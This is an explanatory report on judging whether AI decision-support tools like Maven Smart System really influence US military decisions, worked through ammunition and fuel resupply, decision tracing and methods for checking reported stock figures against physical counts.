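# How to Tell Whether AI Decision-Support Tools Are Really Used in Military Decisions

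## What AI decision support is and where it enters a military decision

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather and interpret information for people who then decide. Only a commander, or an officer acting for the commander, has the authority to decide. Armed forces buy such systems to track supplies, propose plans, find targets and draft reports. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Every major US command now has licences to run it.

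A licence shows that someone is allowed to use the software, but it is harder to find out whether anything a commander does depends on it. In this report, a tool is *incorporated* when its output routinely reaches a named decision in time and sometimes changes it. This is a working definition, not an official one. A tool can be thoroughly incorporated and still be bad, because a wrong stock figure can change an order as easily as a right one.

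### How a headquarters decides

In a decision about supplies, for example, each unit reports how much fuel and ammunition it has, how fast it is using them and what it expects to need. (In the US Army this is the logistics status report, or LOGSTAT.) Staff officers at headquarters combine the reports, compare them with what the depots and trucks can deliver, and recommend who should get what. The commander chooses, an order goes out, and the trucks move. The next round of reports shows what arrived. This repeated sequence of reports, staff work, choice, order and execution is the decision pipeline.

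Much of the middle of a military decision takes place in meetings. A US joint headquarters divides its staff into numbered directorates, such as J3 for operations, J4 for logistics and J5 for plans. Joint Staff J7's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), a guide by military trainers who observe these headquarters, explains how the directorates work together. A temporary planning team takes on one problem. It draws on standing working groups, where the J4 representative, for instance, advises whether supply can support each option. The team then brings its options to a decision board, which the commander or a delegate chairs. The timetable of these meetings is called the "battle rhythm". A headquarters may have more than 100 such teams, groups and boards to choose from and run 30 or 40 of them at once.

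Prescott (2021), in *Improving the Battle Rhythm to Operate at the Speed of Relevance*, describes one turn of the cycle. The commander receives two update briefings a day and may give guidance at them, but traditionally does not make decisions there. The main decisions come at a coordination board at the end of the cycle, and the staff sends the resulting changes to subordinate units in a fragmentary order, a short order that amends an existing one. An assessment board then opens the next cycle by comparing results with the plan. For a joint headquarters in high-intensity fighting, Prescott recommends a cycle of 96 to 120 hours.

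That timetable matters when looking for a tool's influence. By design, the commander decides little at the morning update, so showing a tool's map there every day is weak evidence that the tool influences decisions.

### Six functions

The literature has no single accepted definition of an AI decision-support system. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes one as a system that performs all six functions below.

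| Function | What the software does | Supply example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds, in near-real time, and connects them in one knowledge base | Stock and readiness reports arrive alongside weather and position reports |
| Generate | Produces information fitted to the user's role | A logistics planner sees which units are most likely to run short, with options for resupplying them |
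| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A fuel officer builds a screen that ranks units by days of fuel left |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps needed to put a decision into effect | The software keeps a draft ammunition order current, ready for an officer to review and send |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same knowledge base, in whole or in part | Gun units, depots and transport planners work from one set of stock figures |
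| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | An update passes to the Military Logistics Network Planning System and triggers replanning, with no retyping |

The examples for ingesting, generating and interfacing follow the brief's list. The draft order and the common stock figures come from the brief's proposal for an ammunition-supply tool, which does not yet exist. The fuel screen is an invented example.

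These functions enter the decision process at different points. Ingesting and interfacing mostly replace copying reports between systems, and much of the automating happens after the commander has decided. A headquarters could therefore use a tool all day to move data and format orders while its commander made decisions exactly as before. That would be real use and might save a lot of labour, but it would not show that the tool's advice had affected a decision.

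Generating comes closest to the choice, and it can shape a decision without recommending anything. If the software lists the five units most likely to run short, the staff will probably spend the meeting on those five. They may never discuss a sixth unit that was left off the list because its report was late or wrong.

### What "AI" covers here

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI should name the particular system and its use, because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Militaries have had decision-support software since the 1970s. Early versions relied on elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. A single product may now contain both, along with several other techniques.

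Data fusion joins records from separate sources into one picture. It might establish that a position report, a drone image and a maintenance entry all concern the same truck. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that the Maven deployment at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

Forecasting estimates what will happen next. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models are lacking. A supply forecast involves both, because the fuel a truck burns on a known road depends mostly on physics, while the number of shells an artillery battery fires on a given day depends partly on the enemy.

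Optimisation searches for the best plan within set limits, for example by working out which trucks should carry which loads on which roads. UPS and FedEx do this every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider the army's version mathematically the same problem, though they acknowledge that UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested territory. A routing algorithm does not have to learn from data, and many engineers would hesitate to call it AI. If the stock figures it uses are wrong, it will produce a schedule that looks orderly but is useless.

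Image recognition finds and labels objects in pictures. Maven puts a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage, and a person checks the label. The same technique can count vehicles. Its performance depends on conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

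Language models answer questions in ordinary prose, summarise documents, draft reports and suggest courses of action. Their typical fault is presenting false information confidently, sometimes with an invented justification.

When an officer reports that "the AI" advised sending fuel north, the advice could have come from a table of stock data merged from several sources, a demand forecast, a routing algorithm or a chatbot's summary of a set of slides. An assessor would need different evidence for each.

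A product's components can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic's Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to the time of the CSIS explainer. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Findings about how staff used Maven with one language model may not hold for Maven with another.

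### How Maven spread

"Maven" can mean either a Pentagon programme or the software platform that grew out of it. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed a memo creating a team to bring AI into military operations and put Marine Colonel Drew Cukor in charge. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. The software, Maven Smart System, combines many data feeds on one map and supports targeting, planning and, increasingly, other command work.

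The platform took shape at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg that deploys at short notice. The corps ran its first experiment with it in August 2020. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work there, said the test showed "the art of the possible", and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that it did not go especially well. Developers and soldiers then worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revising, timed to match a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with basic simulations and progressed to units firing live rounds at practice targets.

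By 2022 the system had become central to the corps' targeting, though its users were not necessarily satisfied with it. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, gave the system a "C".

Maven spread as people moved between commands. General Michael Kurilla, who had commanded the corps when Scarlet Dragon started, later led Central Command and took elements of Maven with him, Cogbill told C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported that, after at least ten rounds of experiments, Central Command was actively using the system and the military was also applying it to logistics problems. By early 2026, every combatant command, the top tier of US operational headquarters, held licences for it.

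The evidence is weaker for claims of wider use. For the XVIII Airborne Corps, there are researchers' interviews, an observed exercise and a candid grade from a deputy commander. For "every combatant command", only the licence is firmly established. CSIS describes the commands as users, but that alone does not show which decisions at which headquarters are now made using the software. There is even less public evidence about supply decisions.

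### The stages a tool passes through

Official announcements tend to run together several stages that an assessor has to keep apart.

A *demonstration* shows what a tool can do, but no real decision depends on the tool's output. In 2023 Palantir published a video in which an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and passes one along. CSIS points out that the video showed planned capabilities in a hypothetical scenario.

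People use *prototype* more loosely. It ordinarily means a working version that developers build to try out and revise. A prototype may run on real data and even help with real work, but its users should expect it to change soon.

In an *exercise*, troops practise operating as they might in a conflict, and often test new equipment. They do real staff work, but with artificial stakes. Exercises vary widely in how strict they are. One warrant officer at Scarlet Dragon in December 2025 liked it because it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom is good for invention, but it makes measurements less reliable.

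*Fielding* means issuing a tool to units for their actual duties. A unit can then use the tool in real decisions, but it may keep using its old spreadsheet instead.

A *program of record* is a formally approved acquisition programme recorded in the Pentagon's budget. A March 2026 memo ordered that Maven Smart System become one.

A single event can contain several of these at once. The Department of War's account of the December 2025 exercise, *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, describes an experimental drone releasing smaller drones as a demonstration, a rocket-launcher unit training with targeting data from Maven, and newly fielded air-defence vehicles sending tracks to the corps headquarters. A hurried reader could think all of it was in service.

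A tool at a later stage is not necessarily used more. Central Command was using Maven well before the 2026 memo. The Theater Battle Management Core System, for decades the Air Force's program of record for building the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions, still generates that order. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs had recently done most of the planning behind the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. An assessor can learn from a tool's budget status who pays for it and for how long, but little about how a staff works.

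### Who needs to know, and what they can see

A commander needs to know whether staff used an AI tool in a decision because the commander answers for the order. A commander can watch the staff work, ask where a number came from and send somebody to count the shells. Probasco and colleagues also want commanders to decide when, where and in what context their staff may use such a system. But several three- and four-star headquarters now brief straight from Maven's screens instead of from slides, and a commander cannot tell from a figure on a live screen whether anyone checked it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list as a risk that officers may cross-check less because they assume the system has already done so.

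The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, another battle-management platform. Members of Congress can ask what the money buys and call officials to testify, but the budget doesn't show whether the tools change any decisions. Without some evidence of that, legislators cannot tell whether staffs depend on a tool or merely have it.

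An audit office can learn more because it can ask for internal records and compare them with a programme's commitments, but this works only if those commitments were specific. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems. It found no framework to guide the effort and no tracking of progress toward concrete goals. It also found limited awareness of lessons from earlier experiments, according to CSIS.

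Outside researchers usually have the least information. Classification limits what they can learn about systems in use, and Wood and colleagues admit that writing about the more secret ones takes educated guesswork. They also complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without much scrutiny. Researchers with access can learn more, but they may not be able to publish all of it. For her study of how the corps built Maven, Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended a development exercise. She left quotations unattributed to protect the interviewees' privacy, and omitted details of the system and its application because the military was still using it.

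## Naming the decision and tracing the tool's output to it

An assessor who asks whether the tool is used will nearly always hear yes, because people have logged in and printed charts. It is more useful to ask which recurring decision the tool should help with, who makes it, how often, by what deadline, and what order results from it.

"We use it for ammunition resupply" is too broad to identify the decision, because ammunition resupply involves several. Somebody decides how many shells to request. The next headquarters up decides whether the request is justified. If a type of ammunition is scarce, a higher headquarters decides how much of it each unit may draw (the Army calls this cap the controlled supply rate). A commander may decide to move rockets from one unit to another. Somebody also chooses the trucks and the road. Different people make these decisions on different timetables, so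 a tool could shape one without affecting the others.

For the request, an assessor might record that an Army brigade asks its division for ammunition once a day, and that the brigade's logistics officer (S-4) prepares the request with the support operations officer, who plans deliveries. The request has to reach the division 48 to 72 hours ahead, according to *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025), an article by a major who trains logistics staffs at Fort Irwin. The staff can still adjust it 24 to 48 hours ahead, once they see what the guns have fired. It ends in an operations order that assigns a transport unit a specific delivery. The assessor should also find out which officer can refuse or change the request, because the tool's output has to reach that person.

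*The Battle Is Won in the Decision, Not in the Data*, by two Army officers (Shackelford and Lilly, 2026), puts Maven in the same category as Microsoft Excel. Both turn raw records into information, and a commander still has to apply judgement to it. An S-4 having Excel open all day doesn't show that the brigade used it to make decisions, and the same is true of Maven.

### A working test

Under the working definition, a tool is *incorporated* if it meets four conditions: its output is a routine input to the named decision, the output arrives before the deadline, the person deciding sees it or the order contains it, and it sometimes changes what that person chooses. All four are needed because a tool could meet any three and still not be incorporated.

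A tool can change a decision without becoming a routine input that a headquarters depends on. For example, a contractor's team might visit for a week and run a demand forecast. The forecast arrives on time, the commander reads it, and the team persuades him or her to change an order and send an extra convoy. When the contractors fly home, the staff goes back to its spreadsheet.

A tool can also fail on timing alone. Suppose a forecast arrives every day an hour after the ammunition request is due. The S-4 reads it anyway and occasionally, when the request is running late, uses it to correct the request. The tool is used routinely, reaches the right person and sometimes changes the choice, but only when the staff misses its own deadline. Some deadlines are very firm. In the 72-hour cycle that plans a day's air missions, the target list locks 36 hours before the flying starts. Mikolic-Torreira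 and Probasco explain that adding a target after that forces changes throughout the plan, more than a staff can usually work through in the time left.

The requirement that the decider sees the output, or that the order contains it, is the most open to objection. A sergeant might keep the tool open on a side screen and, when a battalion looks short, mention it to the S-4, who sometimes alters the request. The tool has then influenced the request, although the S-4 never saw its output. But that influence stops when the sergeant is on leave, and the S-4 doesn't know that the remark is based on a forecast, so cannot ask how old its data are. The alternative wording, "or the order contains it", covers software that fills in quantities on an order that an officer signs without opening the tool.

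The last condition excludes a tool that people consult but that doesn't change their decisions. Barron warns staffs against requesting whatever will bring their stocks back to 100 percent instead of working out what the planned operation will consume. A staff with that habit could show its commander an excellent demand forecast every morning and still send the request it would have sent without it.

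The word "sometimes" is deliberately loose because a good tool may agree with an experienced staff on most days. Shackelford and Lilly want commanders to treat AI-generated solutions as starting points and to depart from them when the situation demands it, so a rejected recommendation doesn't prove that the tool is unused. Showing that a choice changed *because* of the tool requires a comparison, which a later section describes.

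### The four steps of ammunition resupply

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the resupply of Army artillery into four steps: forecasting the need, collecting stock reports, preparing the ammunition order and planning the delivery. They propose extending Maven to support all four. The integrated tool is still a proposal, although the Army is developing some of its parts.

The forecast estimates how much the guns and launchers will fire, given the pace of the operation, the planned targets and what the enemy is doing. Jackson's *Black on Ammunition, Green on Forecasting* describes a division artillery headquarters where the logistics section sat in on the targeting meeting and forecast 96 hours ahead. Barron lists several planning tools, including a pre-filled Excel sheet, but she recommends that battalions and smaller units calculate by hand from the Army's published planning factors, because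 that needs no network or computer. Maven already holds the targets that staffs have developed or are still developing. An extended version could estimate ammunition use from those targets and update the estimate as the target list changed.

The U.S. Army's *Munitions Operations* (2023), its manual on ammunition supply, explains how to calculate how much more ammunition a unit needs. Staff take what they expect the unit to fire, subtract what it already has, and apply any limit on supply. For example, a battalion that expects to fire 900 shells over three days and holds 500 needs 400 more.

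The 500 comes from the battalion's LOGSTAT, which also projects its needs 24 to 72 hours ahead. Platoons count what they have, and the company commander answers for the company's report. The battalion S-4 should compare it with the forecast, telephone the company if a number makes no sense, and only then combine it with the others. The brigade repeats the check before reporting to the division. Companies on the move may send their figures as a text message from a vehicle or read them out over the radio, while battalion staffs can usually work in Excel. (The reports have a poor reputation for accuracy, which the next section examines.)

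Compiling them is slow. USAREUR-AF's *Concepts Guide* (2026), a draft training guide that bears the name of US Army Europe and Africa but is labelled "unofficial", describes how the job was done in 2019. The S-4 of a brigade's support battalion logged into separate supply and maintenance systems, telephoned the ammunition supply point and the fuel sergeant, typed the results into a spreadsheet and emailed it to brigade, which took two to four hours on a good day. With Maven, according to the guide, the same officer spends 15 minutes checking and analysing figures the software has already combined, provided the source systems feed it correctly. An assessor would want to time the job before relying on either time. Even if both are right, they measure only the labour saved.

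Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose bringing these reports directly into Maven. The Army Software Factory, an in-house development unit, already has a project, LOG TAK, to digitize LOGSTAT reporting. Connecting LOG TAK to Maven would let a planner compare a battery's remaining shells with the missions it is about to fire.

Staffs at several levels negotiate the ammunition order. At each level, the operations staff validates requests from the level below, and the support operations staff validates those from the units it supplies. They check the need against available stock and any controlled supply rate, and pass upward what they cannot fill. The Company Leader (2021), a website for Army leaders, names two people whom officers often forget: the brigade's ammunition sergeant and its ammunition warrant officer, who work with the artillery battalion's S-4 on resupply. An assessor should talk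 to both, since they are likely to know where the quantities in a request came from.

Staff currently validate the data, find out what is available along the supply chain and write the order by hand. The proposed tool would need live data on depots, stocks and transport units to keep a draft order up to date for them. Maven already keeps this kind of data on artillery units.

A cap on supply can make the forecast irrelevant to how many shells a battalion receives. If the battalion needs 400 shells but the controlled supply rate allows it 250, it gets 250. A better forecast that raised the estimated need to 450 would not change the delivery unless somebody used it to argue for a higher cap. The decision worth tracing that week is the one that set the cap, which a different headquarters made.

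For the delivery, transport managers allocate trucks, distribution planners match them with ammunition that is ready to move, and the operations staff helps turn the result into an order. They must also coordinate with the supply point, the receiving unit and any commander whose area the convoy will cross. The proposed tool would need a live map showing the condition of the routes and the threats along them. Army engineers are already working on route-analysis tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the finished software to produce a delivery plan in minutes, based on how parcel companies schedule deliveries. The staff could then respond faster or spend the time comparing alternatives. Nobody can check that expectation until the Army has a working version.

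### How far the tool goes

It helps to record how much the software does in a given decision. The scale below is provisional, and its examples are illustrative.

| Involvement | Ammunition example | What an assessor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | A screen shows how many rockets each battery has left | The same figure in a request or in the notes of a meeting |
| Warns | An alert appears when a battalion falls below a set stock level | A call, message or request soon after the alert |
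| Recommends | The software proposes moving rockets from one battalion to another | A record of the proposal, the alternatives and the choice |
| Drafts the order | The software fills in the quantities for an officer to edit | Differences between the draft and the signed version |
| Transmits after approval | The software sends the order once an officer has approved it | The approver's name, the time of approval and the order as sent |

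Maven already reaches the bottom row in targeting, where it passes fire orders to artillery units after a human approves them. In supply, a companion draft manual from USAREUR-AF (2026) describes automated alerts tied to the information a commander has asked for. The proposed ammunition tool would draft an order and send it when the commander decided.

The table ranks how much the software does, which is easy to confuse with how much it affects the decision. A system that formats and sends an order may only save someone the typing. Jackson found that even a plain chart can change a battle plan. He was the lead logistics officer for the 2nd Infantry Division's artillery in a computer-simulated exercise, and his account of it doesn't mention AI.

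Logistics planners usually spread ammunition needs evenly over an operation, so their forecast is a straight line. Jackson's team instead forecast each phase separately, based on the volume of fire they expected in it. They predicted that the division would need resupply two days earlier than under the straight-line forecast, in the second phase instead of the third. An unexpected controlled supply rate then cut the supply of important rockets below the daily need. The team could see that two types, the guided M30 and the shorter-range M26A2, would run low or run out around the end of the third phase.

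After looking at the forecast curve, the officers decided not to conserve ammunition. They would fire the M30s first, at long range, and then move the launchers closer to the front to use the M26A2s. If both ran out, they would switch to the M31, a rocket that needed more precise target locations and so more work from the units finding targets. The forecast changed which rockets the division fired first, where it planned to put its launchers and how accurately it might have to locate the enemy, even though it did not recommend a course of action and no software drafted an order. This is the participant's own account of an exercise, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen.

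Warnings can influence decisions just as strongly, sometimes with bad results. Barron describes units that report "amber" as soon as a supply falls below 90 percent and "red" at 70 percent. If a brigade's rule is to send an emergency delivery whenever fuel goes red, whoever chose 70 percent has in effect already decided to send the trucks. In her example, they deliver less than one fuel system's worth. In Jackson's headquarters, which used its own colours, logisticians called ammunition "black" below half of the full stock, but artillery officers reserved the word for having none left. An assessor who sees "black" on a screen therefore has to ask whose definition it follows and what the staff does in response.

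### Where the trail breaks

The most reliable way to trace a tool's output is to start from a signed order and work backwards. If an order sends 400 shells to an artillery battalion on Thursday, the first question is who wrote that number. If the S-4 took it from a request, the next questions are who calculated the request, and from which stock report and forecast. The answers show whether the tool's output appears anywhere in the chain. It also helps to trace a few of the tool's alerts forward to the decisions that followed, because a decision to send nothing leaves no order to start from.

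An assessor who starts at the commander's briefing will often misjudge the tool's influence. A commander may study the tool's map at nine, ask good questions and approve the ammunition plan, even though the S-4 sent the request to division at six. Comparing the two times will usually show that the request came first. The assessor can also miss influence that came before the briefing. In Jackson's headquarters, logistics entered the plan through the targeting meeting and then through several working groups and decision boards. Someone who attended only the commander's briefing might have seen a finished plan and concluded that the forecast had played no part.

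Copying also breaks the trail. A staff officer reads a number from the tool, types it into a slide and perhaps rounds it or corrects it after a phone call. The commander decides from the slide. The tool's log may show only that somebody opened a page, and the slide may not name the source. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how air planners' spreadsheets and slides stop matching as different commands edit their own copies, so a target could stay on one list after a planner had moved it to the no-strike list. With ammunition, the result is usually an outdated number. According to USAREUR-AF's guide, supply slides were out of date by the time the briefing ended. An assessor can take three or four numbers from a slide and ask the person who made it where each came from and, if it came from the tool, whether anybody changed it along the way.

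The tool may also feed a report that nobody acts on. Barron found staffs combining their subordinates' LOGSTATs and passing them upward without analysing them or using them to forecast. A tool that compiled these reports in minutes would improve them without affecting the next delivery. She quotes the 2019 edition of the Army's sustainment manual, which calls it "useless" to give a commander numbers, percentages and colours without analysis and a recommendation. That is a little too strong, given what Jackson's officers did with a chart, though they had asked what the numbers meant for the plan and had the authority to change it.

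### Are decision rights the real problem?

Waller (2026), a professor of supply chain management, thinks authority is the main thing missing. In *The Army doesn't need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture*, he uses "architecture" to mean rules about who may trigger a delivery, on what evidence, and within what limits when communications fail.

Waller's model is vendor-managed inventory, an arrangement from retail. Shops used to order from suppliers separately, each on partial information, so they over-ordered when they panicked and kept extra stock. Now the supplier decides what to send, because it can see sales across the whole network. Waller says that inventories fell and service improved. He then imagines a brigade spread over 200 kilometres, where two battalions send separate emergency requests for fuel over a poor network and overload the available transport. A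 central cell working to agreed rules would coordinate the deliveries. He argues that faster software without such rules would only speed up the disorder.

Some evidence from Army units supports Waller. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin reports that battalions' ammunition plans often lack clear trigger points for requesting resupply. Without one, a tool can show stock falling hour by hour while nobody has a duty to act. Barron warns that a brigade's S-4 may request one quantity through the LOGSTAT while the support operations officer requests another from the division's supply brigade. A better algorithm would not settle which of them the division should believe. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are much keener on the software than Waller is, also write that speeding up a process rarely helps operations much unless decision roles and checking responsibilities change too.

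Waller calls for explicit doctrine on who may order replenishment, but the U.S. Army's ammunition manual already contains much of it. Each level must validate requests from below. Units should try to share ammunition among themselves before requesting emergency air delivery, and the Army's senior headquarters in the theatre must approve requests above the set supply rates. Moving scarce ammunition between units requires input from the combat commander they support, and a logistics command may have to arbitrate. If two battalions still send duplicate emergency requests, staffs may be ignoring the rules or unable to see each other's requests.

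Many of the problems also have little to do with authority. The same Bulletin article attributes poor ammunition planning largely to where staff are located. The battalion S-4 commonly works at a separate command post, a terrain feature away from the officer who directs the guns' fire, and the two lose touch. Barron finds that units are unclear about what to count, run out of time to count it and lose their network connections. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the biggest obstacle is getting data that individual units keep in their own files. Jackson's division changed its plan because of a better forecast, without any change in authority.

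Waller is probably right that clear authority is necessary. His argument gives an assessor a good question to ask early: who may send the trucks, and what would make them do it? If a headquarters cannot answer, there is no named decision to trace the tool's output to. But Waller has not shown that authority matters more than data or forecasting, since his evidence is an analogy with shops and an imagined brigade. Vendor-managed inventory also depends on the supplier having good figures for what the shops sell.

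He suggests a pilot with one type of repair part or medical supply. The Army would measure consumption where troops use the item, give a central cell the right to replenish it, set rules for when the network fails, and see whether shortages and emergency deliveries decreased. The trial is sensible, but it changes the data and the authority at the same time, so if it succeeded, nobody could tell which change caused the improvement. Adding a second group of units with the new measurements and the old decision rights would separate the two effects.

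## Checking the tool's picture of supplies against the real stock

An officer with clear authority to send the trucks will still send them to the wrong battery if the stock figures are wrong. Supply figures are easier to check than most of what appears on a commander's screen, such as estimates of an enemy's intentions, because a sergeant can walk over to the ammunition and count the shells.

### From the gun battery to the screen

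Suppose a screen at division headquarters shows that an artillery battery has 1,000 shells. Someone at the battery reported that number, and may have counted the shells, estimated them or done neither. Barron and her fellow trainers have seen platoons run out of time to count and report "No change". Headquarters will struggle to spot this, because the report arrives on time with today's date on it.

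Two careful counts can also differ in what they include. A combined arms battalion, which mixes tanks and infantry, carries more than 24,000 gallons of fuel in its vehicles just after refuelling. If one company includes that fuel in its report and another reports only what is in its tanker trucks, their combined total is of little use. Barron wants each brigade to define "on hand" and "consumed" before anyone counts.

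Units leave some stock out of their reports on purpose. The National Research Council's *Force Multiplying Technologies for Logistics Support to Military Operations* (2014), a study of Army logistics, describes supply sergeants as experts at putting aside extra items that the supply system has been bad at delivering. A tool that relies on those reports would show less stock than the unit has.

Somebody then types the figure into a spreadsheet or an official system, perhaps with a digit wrong or under the wrong type of shell. People also make numbers up. The U.S. Army's *Dirty Data* compares the repair hours that soldiers enter in GCSS-Army, the Army's main supply and maintenance system, with the hours that technical manuals allow. Most entries were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several, probably because soldiers had to enter something every day. A headquarters that demands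 a daily stock figure could get made-up shell counts for the same reason.

GCSS-Army is a system of record, or official database. Its entries change when somebody records a delivery, which may be well after the truck has left. The U.S. Army's *Data-Informed Munitions Allows Leaders to Make Better Choices* describes a property system for ammunition that covers supply points and other storage sites, while counts of the shells beside the guns reach headquarters through the LOGSTAT. A truckload on the road from a storage site to the guns could appear in both sets of figures or in neither. Soldiers who had served in Afghanistan told the National Research Council's committee that many containers arrived without their radio tags, so nobody could tell what was inside.

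A data feed then copies the figures into the tool. It can stop without anyone noticing, omit a battery that has just moved to another brigade, or count each pallet as a single shell. Reports also get lost on the way, and Barron recommends that units assume a report is lost unless they receive a confirmation. On the screen, a lost report might appear as a blank, a zero or yesterday's number, and only the blank shows that the figure is missing.

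*The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025) describes Army dashboards that run on "real-time data" from GCSS-Army. An assessor should ask what "real-time" refers to. If a clerk records Monday's delivery on Tuesday morning, the dashboard will have shown the wrong stock overnight, even if the feed updates it within seconds of the clerk's entry.

Finally, the tool turns the figures into totals, colours or sentences. Belzer (2018), in *Assessment-based sustainment reporting*, recalls the familiar experience of hearing a unit briefed as "red" and later learning that the report was wrong. A colour makes such mistakes harder to catch because it hides the number, the time of the count and the definition of a full load.

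### Four measures

An assessor can describe the quality of the picture with four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of units whose current figures are in the tool.
- **Age** is the time since somebody counted the stock, not since the tool received the number.
- **Error** is the difference between the tool's figure and a physical count.
- **Direction** is whether the tool tends to show too much or too little.

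The invented example below covers five batteries. At noon, someone saved a copy of the tool's screen while teams counted the shells.

| Battery | Tool shows | Age of figure | Physical count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 6 hours | 760 | +240 |
| B | 620 | 2 hours | 600 | +20 |
| C | 900 | 5 hours | 940 | −40 |
| D | No report | n/a | 410 | n/a |
| E | 500 | 9 hours | 500 | 0 |

Coverage is four out of five, or 80 percent. The median age is five and a half hours. The average error is 75 shells, ignoring plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the tool overstates the stock by an average of 55 shells per reporting battery.

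These errors are barely visible in the brigade total. The tool shows 3,020 shells and the batteries have 3,210, a difference of only 6 percent, because the overstatement at battery A partly cancels the missing report from battery D. A commander who saw only the total would think the data were good, although the staff has the wrong number for one battery and no number for another. Errors therefore have to be measured at the level where people make resupply decisions, which is usually the individual unit and type of ammunition.

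Overestimates and underestimates of stock should be measured separately because they have different effects. If the tool's figure is too high, the staff orders late and the guns may run out of ammunition. If it is too low, trucks make unnecessary journeys. In Barron's example, every combined arms battalion in a brigade asks for 5,000 gallons of fuel that it has no room for. The brigade then requests more than 15,000 unneeded gallons, which puts four fuel trucks and eight soldiers on the road.

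The assessor should pick batteries at random for the count, include those that haven't reported, and give no warning, since a battery that expects visitors will probably update its figures. The people counting shouldn't know what the tool shows. If they arrive after the assessor saved the screen, they must add back what the battery has fired since then and subtract anything delivered. In combat, counting stock may be too dangerous or disruptive to do often, so exercises are the better place to start.

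### How old can a figure be?

Battery A's figure was six hours old. Whether that matters depends on the decision.

Suppose the battery fires 40 shells an hour and a delivery takes 18 hours to arrive. It also keeps a safety stock of 120 shells in case of delays. The staff should order when the remaining shells will only just last until the trucks arrive, with the safety stock untouched:

Reorder point = (40 × 18) + 120 = 840 shells

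The battery has 760 shells left and passed the reorder point two hours ago. The tool still shows 1,000 because the battery has fired 240 since the report, so no order appears to be due.

If the staff orders immediately, the battery will fire another 720 shells before the delivery and have 40 left, so it will have used up most of its safety stock. If the staff waits two more hours for the next report, the battery will have 680 shells when the order goes in. Those will last 17 hours, so the guns will have nothing to fire for the last hour before the trucks arrive.

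The same numbers give the oldest report on which the staff could safely have decided to wait:

Maximum age = (reported stock − reorder point) ÷ firing rate = (1,000 − 840) ÷ 40 = 4 hours

A report of 2,000 shells could have been 29 hours old and still supported the same decision. It is therefore a mistake to set one standard, such as "no data older than six hours", for every unit and kind of supply. A battery close to its reorder point needs to report more often than one with plenty of shells.

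If the staff checks only at fixed times, the calculation has to include the wait until the next check. A staff that checks every three hours could rely on battery A's report for only one hour. The calculation also needs a margin for miscounts. If counts are often 50 shells too high, the four hours shrink to two and three-quarters.

All of this assumes that the firing rate is right. If the battery starts firing 60 shells an hour and keeps it up, the reorder point rises to 1,200. The order would then be late even if a perfect count taken one minute ago showed 1,000 shells. An assessor who checks only the stock figure could miss the error in the firing rate, which is the more serious mistake.

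Software can correct for the age of a count by subtracting expected use since then, which would have brought battery A's figure down to 760. This requires the time of the count, and a tool that stores only the time the report arrived could make many errors. The tool also has to include shells already on order, or the staff may order them twice.

Delays of this length are plausible. In *Data-Centric Command and Control* (2026), McLachlan, the deputy logistics officer of the 25th Infantry Division, imagines a battalion on a Philippine island that suddenly burns much more fuel than planned. He estimates that the change might take 12 to 24 hours to reach the division's supply plan, if it got there at all. In 12 hours, battery A would fire 480 shells.

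### How bad are the reports?

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that LOGSTAT reporting has a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, but they cite Barron's article, so the two accounts are one piece of evidence. According to Barron, trainers repeatedly see that when leaders of brigades rotating through the Army's training centres order their units to do better, the reports start arriving on time but stay largely inaccurate. She doesn't give an error rate.

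Trainers elsewhere have seen related problems. The U.S. Army's *Using LOGSTAT reporting to train as we fight* describes units at Fort Polk, Louisiana, that struggled to forecast their needs and so rarely got beyond reacting to shortages. These accounts are good reason to distrust an unchecked LOGSTAT, but an assessor can't use them to work out whether a particular brigade's shell counts are wrong by 3 percent or 30 percent. Training rotations may also be unrepresentative. Barron notes that units seldom send LOGSTATs at any other time, so trainers see units that are out of practice.

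The Army has several projects to replace manual reporting, but it was still causing problems in 2026. That May, the Army Applications Laboratory acknowledged in *predictive sustainment* (2026), a call for proposals from companies, that delayed, manual reports prevented units from reliably knowing in real time how much fuel, ammunition and water they had.

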